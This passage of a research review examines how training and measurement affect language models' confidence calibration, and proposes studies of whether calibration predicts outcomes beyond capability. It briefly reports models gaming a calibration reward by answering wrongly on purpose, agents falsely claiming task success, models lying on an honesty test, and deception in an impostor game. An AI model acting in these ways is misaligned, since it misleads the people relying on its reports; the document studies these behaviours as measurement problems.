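The researchers tested this on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, from families including Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They had each model answer the same question many times, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but chat models and base models that reasoned before answering were not.

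GPT-4 is the best-known example of a model that lost calibration in post-training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as evidence that standard reinforcement learning often erodes calibration. Yet *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on medical exam questions. When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 96 per cent, it was right 93 per cent of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right 55 per cent of the time at similar confidence. GPT-4 could have lost calibration in post-training and still be better calibrated than GPT-3.5, because the two models also differ in knowledge, size and much else. To isolate the effect of post-training, researchers have to compare the same model before and after it.

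Evidence on more recent models is mixed. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) describe conflicting findings and say it remains unclear how post-training affects models' ability to assess themselves. Some of the findings may conflict because confidence was measured in different ways. Damani and colleagues cite earlier work in which chat models' stated percentages were better calibrated than their token probabilities, so post-training could harm the calibration of one measure without harming that of the other.

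### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues also tested a remedy. Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge and false confidence costs nothing. Their method has the model state a confidence *q* with each answer and subtracts the Brier score from the reward. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

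$$p - \left[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when the model states its true chance of being right. The first term rises with that chance, so the model also gains by choosing the best answer it can find.

They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages. They removed some of the necessary passages to create real uncertainty. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

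| | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other tests: accuracy | Other tests: calibration error | Other tests: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Rewarded for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

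The last two rows show the effect of the calibration reward. On HotpotQA, it reduced calibration error by 34 points and accuracy by less than one. On the other tests, calibration error fell by more than half and accuracy rose slightly. The improvement in AUROC shows that the model did more than lower all its confidence figures by the same amount.

In the first two rows, ordinary training appears to improve calibration on HotpotQA, but the calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 only because accuracy rose by 23 points. After this training, the Brier scores equalled the shares of wrong answers (0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on the other tests), as they would if the model gave every answer 100 per cent confidence. Before training, its average confidence was probably about 93 per cent. On the other tests, accuracy hardly changed, so the extra confidence increased the calibration error.

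The model learned something general from the calibration reward, but less than the HotpotQA figure suggests. A calibration error of 0.21 on new subjects is still large. The trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

Damani and colleagues found much the same when they trained a model on mathematics, but one variant lost accuracy on unfamiliar subjects. For that variant, they first had the model imitate 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty. It had the lowest calibration error on those subjects, 0.18, but its accuracy was 43.8 per cent, compared with 47.8 per cent for the untrained model. They suspect that the imitation stage made the model forget things. The version without this stage reached 50.9 per cent, so better calibration doesn't require a loss of accuracy, though a particular training method may still cause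 one.

A separate model can provide the confidence estimates. A second network, trained to judge the first model's answers, had a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other tests. The first model's answers didn't change, so its accuracy stayed the same.

### How the choice of reward affects overconfidence

A badly chosen reward can make a model answer wrongly on purpose. If the Brier score is the whole reward, a model that gives an absurd answer with zero confidence gets a perfect score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, work out which combinations avoid this. With a weight *k* on the Brier score, a model that states its true chance of being right can expect

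$$p - k\,p(1-p)$$

If *k* is 2 and the model has a 30 per cent chance of being right, its expected reward is −0.12, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. The reward therefore favours giving up on hard questions. If *k* is 1 or less, an honest attempt always has at least as high an expected reward as giving up. Tan and colleagues found that models learned to answer selectively in this way on practical datasets when the reward allowed it. Such a model would look well calibrated but less capable than it is.

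Even among rewards that avoid this problem, the choice affects whether a model errs towards overconfidence or underconfidence. One of their rewards gives *q* for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, where *q* is the model's stated confidence. If the model has a 70 per cent chance of being right, stating 90 per cent lowers its expected reward by 0.13, while stating 50 per cent lowers it by 0.05. Under the Brier score, either error lowers it by 0.04. A model that learned perfectly would state 70 per cent under either reward, but real training is imperfect. In their experiments, rewards that penalise overconfidence more heavily tended to produce less confident models.

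Two developers could therefore start from the same base model, reward calibration in different but equally defensible ways, and release models with different levels of overconfidence. Researchers are still refining these methods. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as in its final answer to try to improve calibration without losing much accuracy.

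### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

A lower calibration error doesn't show what the model has learned. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) warns that models may improve on confidence tasks through heuristics, without any access to their own internal states. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer investigated this in ten small open models in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (September 2026).

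The researchers used multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, and had the models predict their accuracy on each question before answering it. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the right option, which is its success rate on that question. For training, the researchers added small components to each model, along with a probe that reads a prediction from its internal activity. The test questions came from topics left out of training, such as ophthalmology.

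Before training, the models' stated percentages were almost unrelated to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04 across questions. After training, the correlation was 0.73, and it had improved for every model on every dataset. Some of the gain may come from the change in method, since the first figure uses stated percentages and the second uses the probe.

The trained predictions followed one of two signals. The first was accuracy itself. The second was consistency, meaning how strongly a model concentrates its probability on one option, whether or not that option is right. If $p_j$ is the probability of option *j* and there are *M* options,

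$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j}{\ln M}$$

A model that puts 97 per cent on a wrong option and 1 per cent on each of the other three has a consistency of 0.88 but an accuracy of 0.01.

On medical questions, one Qwen model's predictions correlated 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. It greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, its predictions correlated 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The arithmetic test used easy multiplication problems, which closely resemble the other arithmetic in the training set. When the researchers tested arithmetic-trained models on science or medical questions, the predictions again followed consistency. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely predictions followed consistency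 rather than accuracy.

This limits how far calibration can be separated from capability. On questions like those in its training data, a model can learn how often it is right, including on topics where it is confidently wrong. On other questions it has to rely on how consistent its answers are. Consistency is a good guide only if the model usually has its facts right, because it can't easily detect a false belief that it holds firmly. Suppose two models each put 90 per cent of their probability on one option throughout a test, but one is right 85 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. If their training taught them to report consistency, they will express the same confidence, and the less knowledgeable model will be far more overconfident.

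The experiment provides weaker evidence about changing calibration within a working chat model. While the add-on components are active, the model can only predict its accuracy, not answer questions. An engineer would have to switch them off to get an answer, so they are more like a measuring instrument attached to the model than a change in its traits.

Other work suggests that such training draws on information that models already contain. In *Confidence is Not Competence*, Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) found that a simple probe of a model's internal activity could read the model's estimate of whether it would solve a problem before it started. That estimate often didn't match the outcome. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* tests the related idea that training mainly connects existing signals of uncertainty to the confidence a model reports.

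### The same accuracy reached in different ways

Researchers can also change a model's capability and see whether its calibration changes too. In *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, researchers did this by using smaller models, damaging part of a model's stored knowledge, cutting its reasoning short, or supplying it with evidence. They also used quantization, which stores a model's parameters with less numerical precision to save memory.

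Models that reached similar accuracy in different ways often differed dramatically in calibration and overconfidence, so calibration does not simply follow capability. Models were much more overconfident when their knowledge was partial or out of date than when they knew nothing or answered from supplied evidence. In some narrow ranges, models lost a good deal of capability while their confidence stayed high.

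A model that learned the name of a company's chief executive before a change of leadership can still give the old name, and nothing it learned marks that name as wrong. A model with no information about the company has no particular name to favour. If a test includes enough questions where a model's information is outdated and enough where it has none, two models could have the same accuracy while one is far more confident in its mistakes.

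Temperature scaling doesn't show whether equally capable models would differ in calibration if nobody had adjusted their confidence. This study shows that they can, because they store and use knowledge differently. It also suggests comparing released models that differ in this way, such as one that answers from memory and one that searches the web. However, the researchers chose their manipulations partly to produce contrasts, so the differences among models people use could be smaller.

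### Temperature and metacognitive information

Cacioli's study, which supplied the invented models J and L and the case against meta-*d′* for open questions, also tested real models. Cacioli asked each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, for 224,000 answers. Unlike in Guo and colleagues' method, changing the temperature here can change the answer, because the model picks each word at random according to the rescaled probabilities, and a higher temperature makes unlikely words more common.

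Accuracy fell as the temperature rose. Normalized metacognitive information is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1, it varied by only 0.009 to 0.027 for three of the four models. For the fourth, the base version of Llama 3, it varied by 0.103, and the model's confidence became more informative as its accuracy fell.

Temperature scaling changes calibration error without changing accuracy. Here, accuracy changed but metacognitive information stayed nearly the same. This is not quite the reverse result, because metacognitive information measures something closer to discrimination than to calibration.

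At a temperature of 1, metacognitive information on TriviaQA, the larger of the two question sets, ranged from 0.151 to 0.300, a 1.98-fold spread. Earlier versions of the study had a more striking headline, that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence. The rank correlation between the two was −1.00. Cacioli later found that the program marking the answers was biased against wordy models. It often rejected a correct answer that was part of a longer sentence. In a check against 1,200 human judgements, it had missed 53 per cent of one model's correct answers and 26 per cent of another's. Correcting this changed the results considerably:

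| Model | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after | Metacognitive information before | Metacognitive information after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.276 | 0.263 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.143 | 0.151 |

Mistral had been the least accurate model, with the most informative confidence. Under the new marking, it ranked in the middle of the group on accuracy and third on informativeness. The rank correlation weakened to −0.80 on TriviaQA and to 0.00 on the other set, Natural Questions, and Cacioli withdrew the claim of an inverse relationship. About 18 per cent of the answers that the new marking still rejects are correct, and this share differs between models.

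Even with correct marking, four models were too few to support the original claim. They can be ranked in 24 ways, so two unrelated scores will give a correlation of exactly −1.00 one time in 24, and −0.80 or lower one time in six. The marking error matters more because it affected both scores. It lowered Mistral's accuracy and made its confidence look more informative, probably because Mistral was less confident in many of the correct answers that the marking program rejected. Testing more models with the same program would have made the false result look more certain.

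In another comparison before and after post-training, using the two Llama models, post-training raised accuracy on TriviaQA by about 11 points. Metacognitive information fell from 0.300 to 0.263 on TriviaQA but rose from 0.145 to 0.157 on Natural Questions, so the results show no consistent effect. The subject of the questions mattered at least as much. Gemma's metacognitive information ranged from 0.079 for science and technology to 0.275 for popular culture, a wider spread than the one between models.

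### From one model to many

An experiment on one model shows that a developer *could* change its calibration separately. The correlation across models depends on how much developers' choices actually differ. Suppose one part of a model's calibration score follows from its capability and has a standard deviation of 10 points across models. Another part depends on the developer's choices, is unrelated to capability and has a standard deviation of *s* points. The correlation between calibration and capability is then

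$$r = \frac{10}{\sqrt{100 + s^2}}$$

| Standard deviation of developers' choices (*s*) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.00 |
| 5 points | 0.89 |
| 10 points | 0.71 |
| 20 points | 0.45 |

If all developers train their models the same way, the correlation is perfect, as it was for the invented models D to G. The 34-point effect of Damani and colleagues' reward shows that a large *s* is possible, but not how large *s* is among released models. Developers' choices may also be related to capability. If only the richest companies rewarded calibration, the correlation would become stronger, but calibration would be no harder to change separately from capability.

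Experiments can help explain differences that researchers have already observed between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, two models with about 46 per cent accuracy differed by 31 points in calibration error. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, changing the reward produced a difference of about the same size, while accuracy stayed nearly the same. This makes it plausible that training explains the gap on the exam, but only the developers could confirm it. Similarly, an instruction to be honest made Llama 2 models lie less on MASK, but that doesn't show why one company's models lie less than another's.

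The direct evidence also comes mostly from small open models. Damani and colleagues trained models from a single Qwen base, and Cacioli tested four models. Frontier models may respond differently to the same training, especially if their developers already reward calibration.

To find out why models differ in calibration, researchers could give the same calibration training to 50 unrelated base models, then test them on new subjects. If the differences largely disappeared, they probably came from developers' choices. If they remained and correlated with capability, that would suggest that calibration on unfamiliar questions depends on what a model knows, as Yax and colleagues' results imply. If they remained but didn't correlate with capability, and the same models were well calibrated on every new subject, that would be good evidence of a separate trait. Yax and colleagues' study is the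 closest to this experiment so far, but its ten models, some closely related, are too few to tell these outcomes apart.

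## What calibration scores predict beyond capability

Damani and colleagues' experiment showed that training can change a model's calibration while barely affecting its accuracy. A buyer will care about that change only if it affects something outside the test, such as how often people act on wrong answers. Researchers can check this by measuring how much calibration scores improve predictions based on capability alone, which is called incremental validity.

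### Adding calibration to a regression

Hierarchical regression measures this improvement in two steps. A researcher first predicts the outcome from capability alone and notes *R*², the share of the outcome's variance that the prediction explains. The researcher then adds calibration and notes how much *R*² increases. With *y* for the outcome, *x* for capability and *c* for calibration, the gain is

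$$\Delta R^2 = \frac{(r_{yc} - r_{yx}\,r_{xc})^2}{1 - r_{xc}^2}$$

The product $r_{yx}r_{xc}$ is the correlation that calibration would have with the outcome if capability were the only link between them.

Suppose that, across many models, an outcome correlates 0.6 with capability and 0.5 with calibration, and that capability and calibration correlate 0.5 with each other. Capability alone explains 36 per cent of the variance. It also accounts for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of calibration's correlation with the outcome, which leaves 0.20:

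$$\Delta R^2 = \frac{0.20^2}{1 - 0.25} \approx 0.053$$

The two scores together explain 41.3 per cent of the variance, 5.3 percentage points more than capability alone. Calibration alone would explain 25 per cent, but most of that overlaps with capability. Entering capability first attributes the whole overlap to capability, which makes this a strict test of what calibration adds.

*R*² never falls when a researcher adds another score, even a useless one. In this example, a column of random numbers would add 3.6 per cent on average with 20 models and 6.4 per cent with 12, so a gain of 5.3 per cent with 12 models would not be evidence that the added score predicts anything.

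### How noise in the capability score creates a false gain

Noise in the control is a more serious problem, and it is why a second IQ test could be mistaken for a test of rationality. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) show in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* that larger samples make the problem worse. In their example, ice cream sales and swimming pool drownings both rise on hot days, so controlling for temperature should remove the link between them. They simulated 120 days of data, using people's ratings of how hot it felt as the control, with a reliability of 0.40. Ice cream sales still appeared to predict drownings in 92 per cent of 10,000 simulations, because controlling for the ratings removed only part of temperature's influence.

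The same can happen with AI models. Suppose true capability is the only thing that drives an outcome, with a correlation of 0.7, and that it also correlates 0.6 with the calibration score. Calibration will then correlate 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 with the outcome, and it would add nothing to a perfect measure of capability. But suppose the capability score has a reliability of only 0.5. Its correlations with the outcome and with calibration shrink to 0.495 and 0.424. Their product is 0.21, so the regression attributes only half of the 0.42 to capability:

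$$\Delta R^2 = \frac{(0.42 - 0.21)^2}{1 - 0.18} \approx 0.054$$

Calibration appears to add 5.4 per cent, slightly more than in the first example, although it has no link to the outcome except through capability. With a reliability of 0.8, the false gain is about 1 per cent. The standard approximation gives these chances that the false gain will be statistically significant:

| Independent models | Capability reliability 0.5 | Capability reliability 0.8 |
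|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19% | 8% |
| 50 | 46% | 14% |
| 100 | 76% | 24% |

The figure should be 5 per cent in every case, but it rises with the number of models because a larger sample makes any correlation easier to detect, including one that the regression assigns to the wrong score.

A false gain can still be useful to a buyer who has only a noisy capability score, because adding the calibration score does improve the prediction. But the improvement isn't evidence that calibration is a separate trait, and a better capability score would improve the prediction more.

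Random error is easier to reduce when testing AI models than when testing people. The 12 benchmarks in Ilić and Gignac's study correlated 0.73 with each other on average, so their average score would have a reliability of about 0.97, and the false gain would almost disappear. A narrow capability measure is a bigger risk. Scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, are very consistent between halves of the test, but they correlated only 0.83 with general capability among Ren and colleagues' chat models. As a measure of general capability, MMLU therefore behaves like one with a reliability of about 0.69, which would produce a false gain of 2.3 per cent in this example.

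### Correcting for the noise

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation modelling, which estimates a latent capability factor from several benchmarks and predicts the outcome from that factor instead of the noisy scores. With a single capability score of known reliability, the correction is to divide that score's correlations by the square root of its reliability. In the second example, this restores 0.495 and 0.424 to 0.7 and 0.6 and removes the false gain.

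The same correction shows how fragile the first example is. If the capability score there has a reliability of 0.8, the gain falls from 5.3 to 2.3 per cent. It disappears completely when the reliability is

$$\frac{r_{yx}\,r_{xc}}{r_{yc}} = \frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.5} = 0.6$$

Researchers who don't know the reliability of their capability score can report this break-even value, and readers can judge whether the actual reliability is likely to be higher. Westfall and Yarkoni did a similar analysis of personality questionnaires from 604 adults. A trait called honesty-humility predicted illegal drug use beyond five standard traits only if the questionnaires had a reliability of at least 0.78. Their estimated average reliability was 0.74, so the evidence for a separate contribution was weak at best.

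The correction also makes the estimate less certain, so it takes more data to detect a real gain. The table gives the approximate sample sizes needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting one in Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations. The partial correlation is the correlation between calibration and the outcome after removing capability's influence from both. It is 0.29 in the first example.

| Partial correlation | Perfect capability score | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.4 |
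|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 | 180 | 1,200 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 400 | 2,300 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 1,600 | Probably tens of thousands |

These figures assume that the new score is perfectly reliable and correlates 0.7 with the control. If that correlation is only 0.3, a score with a reliability of 0.8 requires hardly more data than a perfectly reliable one. The figures also assume independent cases, and hundreds of related AI models may provide only as much information as a few dozen independent ones.

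### Outcomes that reuse the confidence scores

The choice of outcome to predict matters as much as the statistics. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue that overconfident mistakes cause harm when people use a model, and that poor calibration undermines research that relies on models to grade answers or generate training data. Both claims are plausible, but testing them requires an outcome that isn't calculated from the same confidence figures as the calibration score.

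Cacioli's study of four small open models shows what happens otherwise. The outcome was abstention gain, the rise in accuracy when a model keeps only the half of its answers with the highest confidence. The models' order on this gain matched their order on metacognitive information exactly, a rank correlation of 1.00. For three of the models, the figures on TriviaQA were:

| Model | Accuracy on all answers | Accuracy on the more confident half | Gain (points) | Metacognitive information |
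|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Base | 47.8% | 74.0% | 26.3 | 0.300 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 58.4% | 82.8% | 24.4 | 0.263 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 62.7% | 80.1% | 17.4 | 0.151 |

The perfect correlation is almost guaranteed by the arithmetic, because both scores use the same answers and confidence figures to measure how much more accurate the high-confidence answers are than the low-confidence ones. If Llama 3 Base got 74 per cent right in the more confident half and 47.8 per cent overall, it must have got about 21.6 per cent right in the other half. Calculating metacognitive information from these accuracy figures, with two confidence groups instead of Cacioli's eight, gives 0.21, 0.19 and 0.10 for the three models, in the same order as the published values.

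Cacioli also concludes that accuracy doesn't track the gain, but the models' accuracy ranking implies a rank correlation of −0.80 between the two. Four models are too few to show that metacognitive information helps predict the gain beyond what accuracy already predicts.

The abstention gain is still useful to know for anyone who plans to use a model this way. A researcher could make it an independent outcome by measuring confidence discrimination on history questions and the abstention gain on medical ones. Having different people or programs mark the two sets would prevent a marking error from affecting both scores.

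### Outcomes from outside the test

Other outcomes are further removed from the confidence scores, but each has its own complications:

| Outcome | Source of the data | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting returns | Bets based on a model's forecasts | Market prices and betting rules also affect profit |
| Users' reliance | People's decisions to accept or check an answer | People may respond to tone more than to calibration |
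| False reports of success | An agent's report, compared with a test it can't see | Capable agents have fewer failures to misreport |
| Incidents in deployment | Company logs or public reports | Incidents are rare and depend on how people use the model |

The number of false success reports an agent makes per task depends heavily on its capability, but the share of its failures that it misreports depends much less on capability. Suppose agent P fails 300 of 1,000 programming tasks and claims success on 120 of those failures, while agent Q fails 50 and claims success on 40. Agent Q makes a third as many false reports, but it misreports 80 per cent of its failures and agent P only 40 per cent. An employer may care more about false reports per task, but the share of failures misreported is a better test of whether calibration or honesty matters separately from capability.

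Incident counts have a similar problem. A model used ten times as often will have about ten times as many incidents if the risk per use is the same, and companies may give their riskiest work to the most capable models. A fair comparison needs the incident rate for similar uses, which usually only the developer can calculate.

A calibration score and the outcome it is tested against can also share a method, such as rating by a language model, even when they share no data. In Contreras's study of 25 models, self-reported responsiveness correlated 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. A calibration score that relies on a language-model judge might predict another such judge's ratings but not what people do.

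### Forecasting returns

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, worked out how forecasting accuracy turns into profit. On markets such as Kalshi, a contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 50 cents implies a 50 per cent chance. Let *p* be a model's forecast, *q* the market price, and *y* 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For someone who buys 2(*p* − *q*) contracts, or sells them if that number is negative, the profit before trading costs is

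$$2(p-q)(y-q) = \underbrace{(q-y)^2 - (p-y)^2}_{\text{improvement on the market's Brier score}} + \underbrace{(p-q)^2}_{\text{disagreement with the market}}$$

Profit is therefore partly the Brier score in another form, and a correlation between the two is partly built in.

Because of the disagreement term, a badly calibrated forecaster can make money, while one who always agrees with a well-calibrated market earns nothing. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, the market price is 50 cents, the forecast is 90 per cent and the true chance is 60 per cent. The forecast's expected Brier score is worse than the market's by 0.08, but the disagreement term is 0.16, so the expected profit is 8 cents.

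Gu and colleagues report calibration error and simulated returns for 12 models. The two correlate at −0.32, but the 95% interval, from −0.76 to 0.31, is too wide to tell whether better-calibrated models earn more. Returns correlate at 0.59 with a score based on the Brier rule, but at −0.15 without Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6, the only two models that made money. The figures use whichever betting rule suited each model best, and the number of markets each model forecast ranges from about 3,000 to 30,000.

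Groups of models with much better calibration didn't reliably earn more. Seven models with an average calibration error of 0.024 lost 8.6 per cent, while three with an average error of 0.082 lost 7.2 per cent. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), based on the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, also finds that models rank differently on the Brier score, calibration error and market return.

None of these comparisons controls for general capability. Individual returns are also noisy. In a live test, a Gemini 3 agent turned $200 into about $361 in 26 days, an 80 per cent return, but excluding its three best and three worst trades reduced the return to 24 per cent.

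### Honesty and success as an impostor

Success in a game of deception is a more independent outcome to compare with honesty scores. In Among Us, a few impostors try to eliminate the other players, called crewmates, without being found out. *Lies We Can See* describes a Minecraft version with two impostors and six crewmates. Twelve vision-language models, which process images as well as text, played 1,152 matches, each controlling the impostors in 96. The researchers also ran the MASK honesty test on every model, expecting the more honest ones to be worse impostors.

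The correlation between honesty and impostor win rate was −0.16 (*p* = 0.61), with a 95% interval of about −0.67 to 0.45. In an analysis of individual matches, a ten-point increase in honesty was associated with 8 per cent lower odds of winning (interval from 20 per cent lower to 6 per cent higher). The researchers call the comparison exploratory and draw no conclusion. With 12 models, they could have reliably detected only a correlation of about 0.73 or stronger.

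The comparison also doesn't control for capability. Crewmate win rates would be a good control because crewmates have much less reason to lie. Models' win rates as impostors and as crewmates had a correlation of 0.71, so general skill at the game may account for half of the variance in impostor success. Adding MASK scores to a prediction based on crewmate win rates would show whether honesty helps predict impostor success beyond that skill, and the researchers already have the data.

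Changing a model's settings can affect results more than switching to another model. In one version of the game, raising GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort cut its impostor win rate from 58 to 21 per cent, a larger difference than the gap between the best and worst of the 12 models. With more reasoning, the model kept waiting for a chance to attack without witnesses, which gave the crewmates time to finish their tasks. A study that uses an honesty test to predict outcomes on a task therefore has to run both with the same settings.

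### Tests that control for capability

Few studies seem to test whether calibration or honesty predicts a real outcome after controlling for capability, though research on how people rely on AI advice may include some. The closest test covered here uses safety scores instead. Wang and colleagues used three agent-safety benchmarks to predict success on 40 simulated customer-service tasks. Their capability measure combined MMLU with GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

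Capability had a rank correlation of 0.60 with task success across 20 models. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found no significant link between any safety score and success. The partial correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.19, but the widest intervals reached −0.79 and 0.62. The study could reliably detect only partial correlations of about 0.62 or larger, which would add roughly 25 per cent to the explained variance. It would probably have missed a gain like the 5.3 per cent in the first example.

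The AgentHarm safety score did predict another outcome well. Agents that completed less of its harmful work also tended to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), with a partial correlation of 0.72 and an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so Wang and colleagues treat the result as evidence of convergent validity. The tests used different prompts and scoring, which makes the result less circular than Cacioli's, but it still predicts one behaviour from a similar one.

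*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) uses "calibration" to mean the match between a model's description of its own altruism and its choices, and reports that better-calibrated models were also more predictable. The three best-calibrated models varied half as much across scenarios as the poorly calibrated ones (standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.28). However, both measures come from the same choices, and a model that is altruistic 85 per cent of the time has less room to vary than one at 56 per cent. The comparison also does not appear to adjust for capability.

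### A feasible study

False reports of success would be a practical outcome to measure in a first proper test. A researcher could give open models programming tasks with hidden tests and ask each model whether it had succeeded. The tasks should be hard enough that every model fails at least 200 of them. With 200 failures, a false-report rate of 50 per cent would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the outcome would be reliable if models differed by about 15 points.

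The capability score should average at least ten benchmarks, including programming and agentic tasks, because a test of factual knowledge would miss much of what the outcome requires. The calibration score should come from different questions, with percentages from one set and decisions to decline from another, and these two measures should enter the regression separately. Şenol and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Haiku declined more often than any other model they tested but was unremarkable at calibration, while Claude 5 Sonnet ranked first overall because it was much better calibrated on what it asserted. They also found that a model's refusal to invent citations didn't predict whether it would refuse to invent a value missing from a document, so a narrow honesty score may predict only the behaviour it tests.

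If capability explains 36 per cent of the outcome and has almost no measurement error, the smallest gains that the study could reliably detect are:

| Independent models | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|
| 30 | 16% |
| 60 | 8% |
| 100 | 5% |

Sixty models from unrelated families would be a realistic target and enough to detect a contribution that matters in practice. The researcher should choose the scores and analysis in advance, resample whole families to estimate the margins of error, and check that the prediction works for developers left out of the analysis.

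Adding people's reliance as a second outcome would require more data collection. In Contreras's study, each model received a median of 37 human ratings on each trait, and the reliability of the averages was only 0.31 to 0.62. Reaching 0.8 would take roughly 90 to 330 ratings per model. Decisions to accept or check an answer may be less noisy than trait ratings, but a pilot study would have to test this.

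An experiment would need fewer models. A researcher could train two versions of each of about 35 base models, rewarding one for right answers and the other for both right answers and calibration, as Damani and colleagues did. Comparing the two versions on the same tasks would largely remove the effect of capability differences between base models. About 35 pairs would be enough to detect an average change in false reports of half a standard deviation across pairs. If the versions trained for calibration misreported fewer of the tasks that both versions failed, a difference in capability would be unlikely to explain it.
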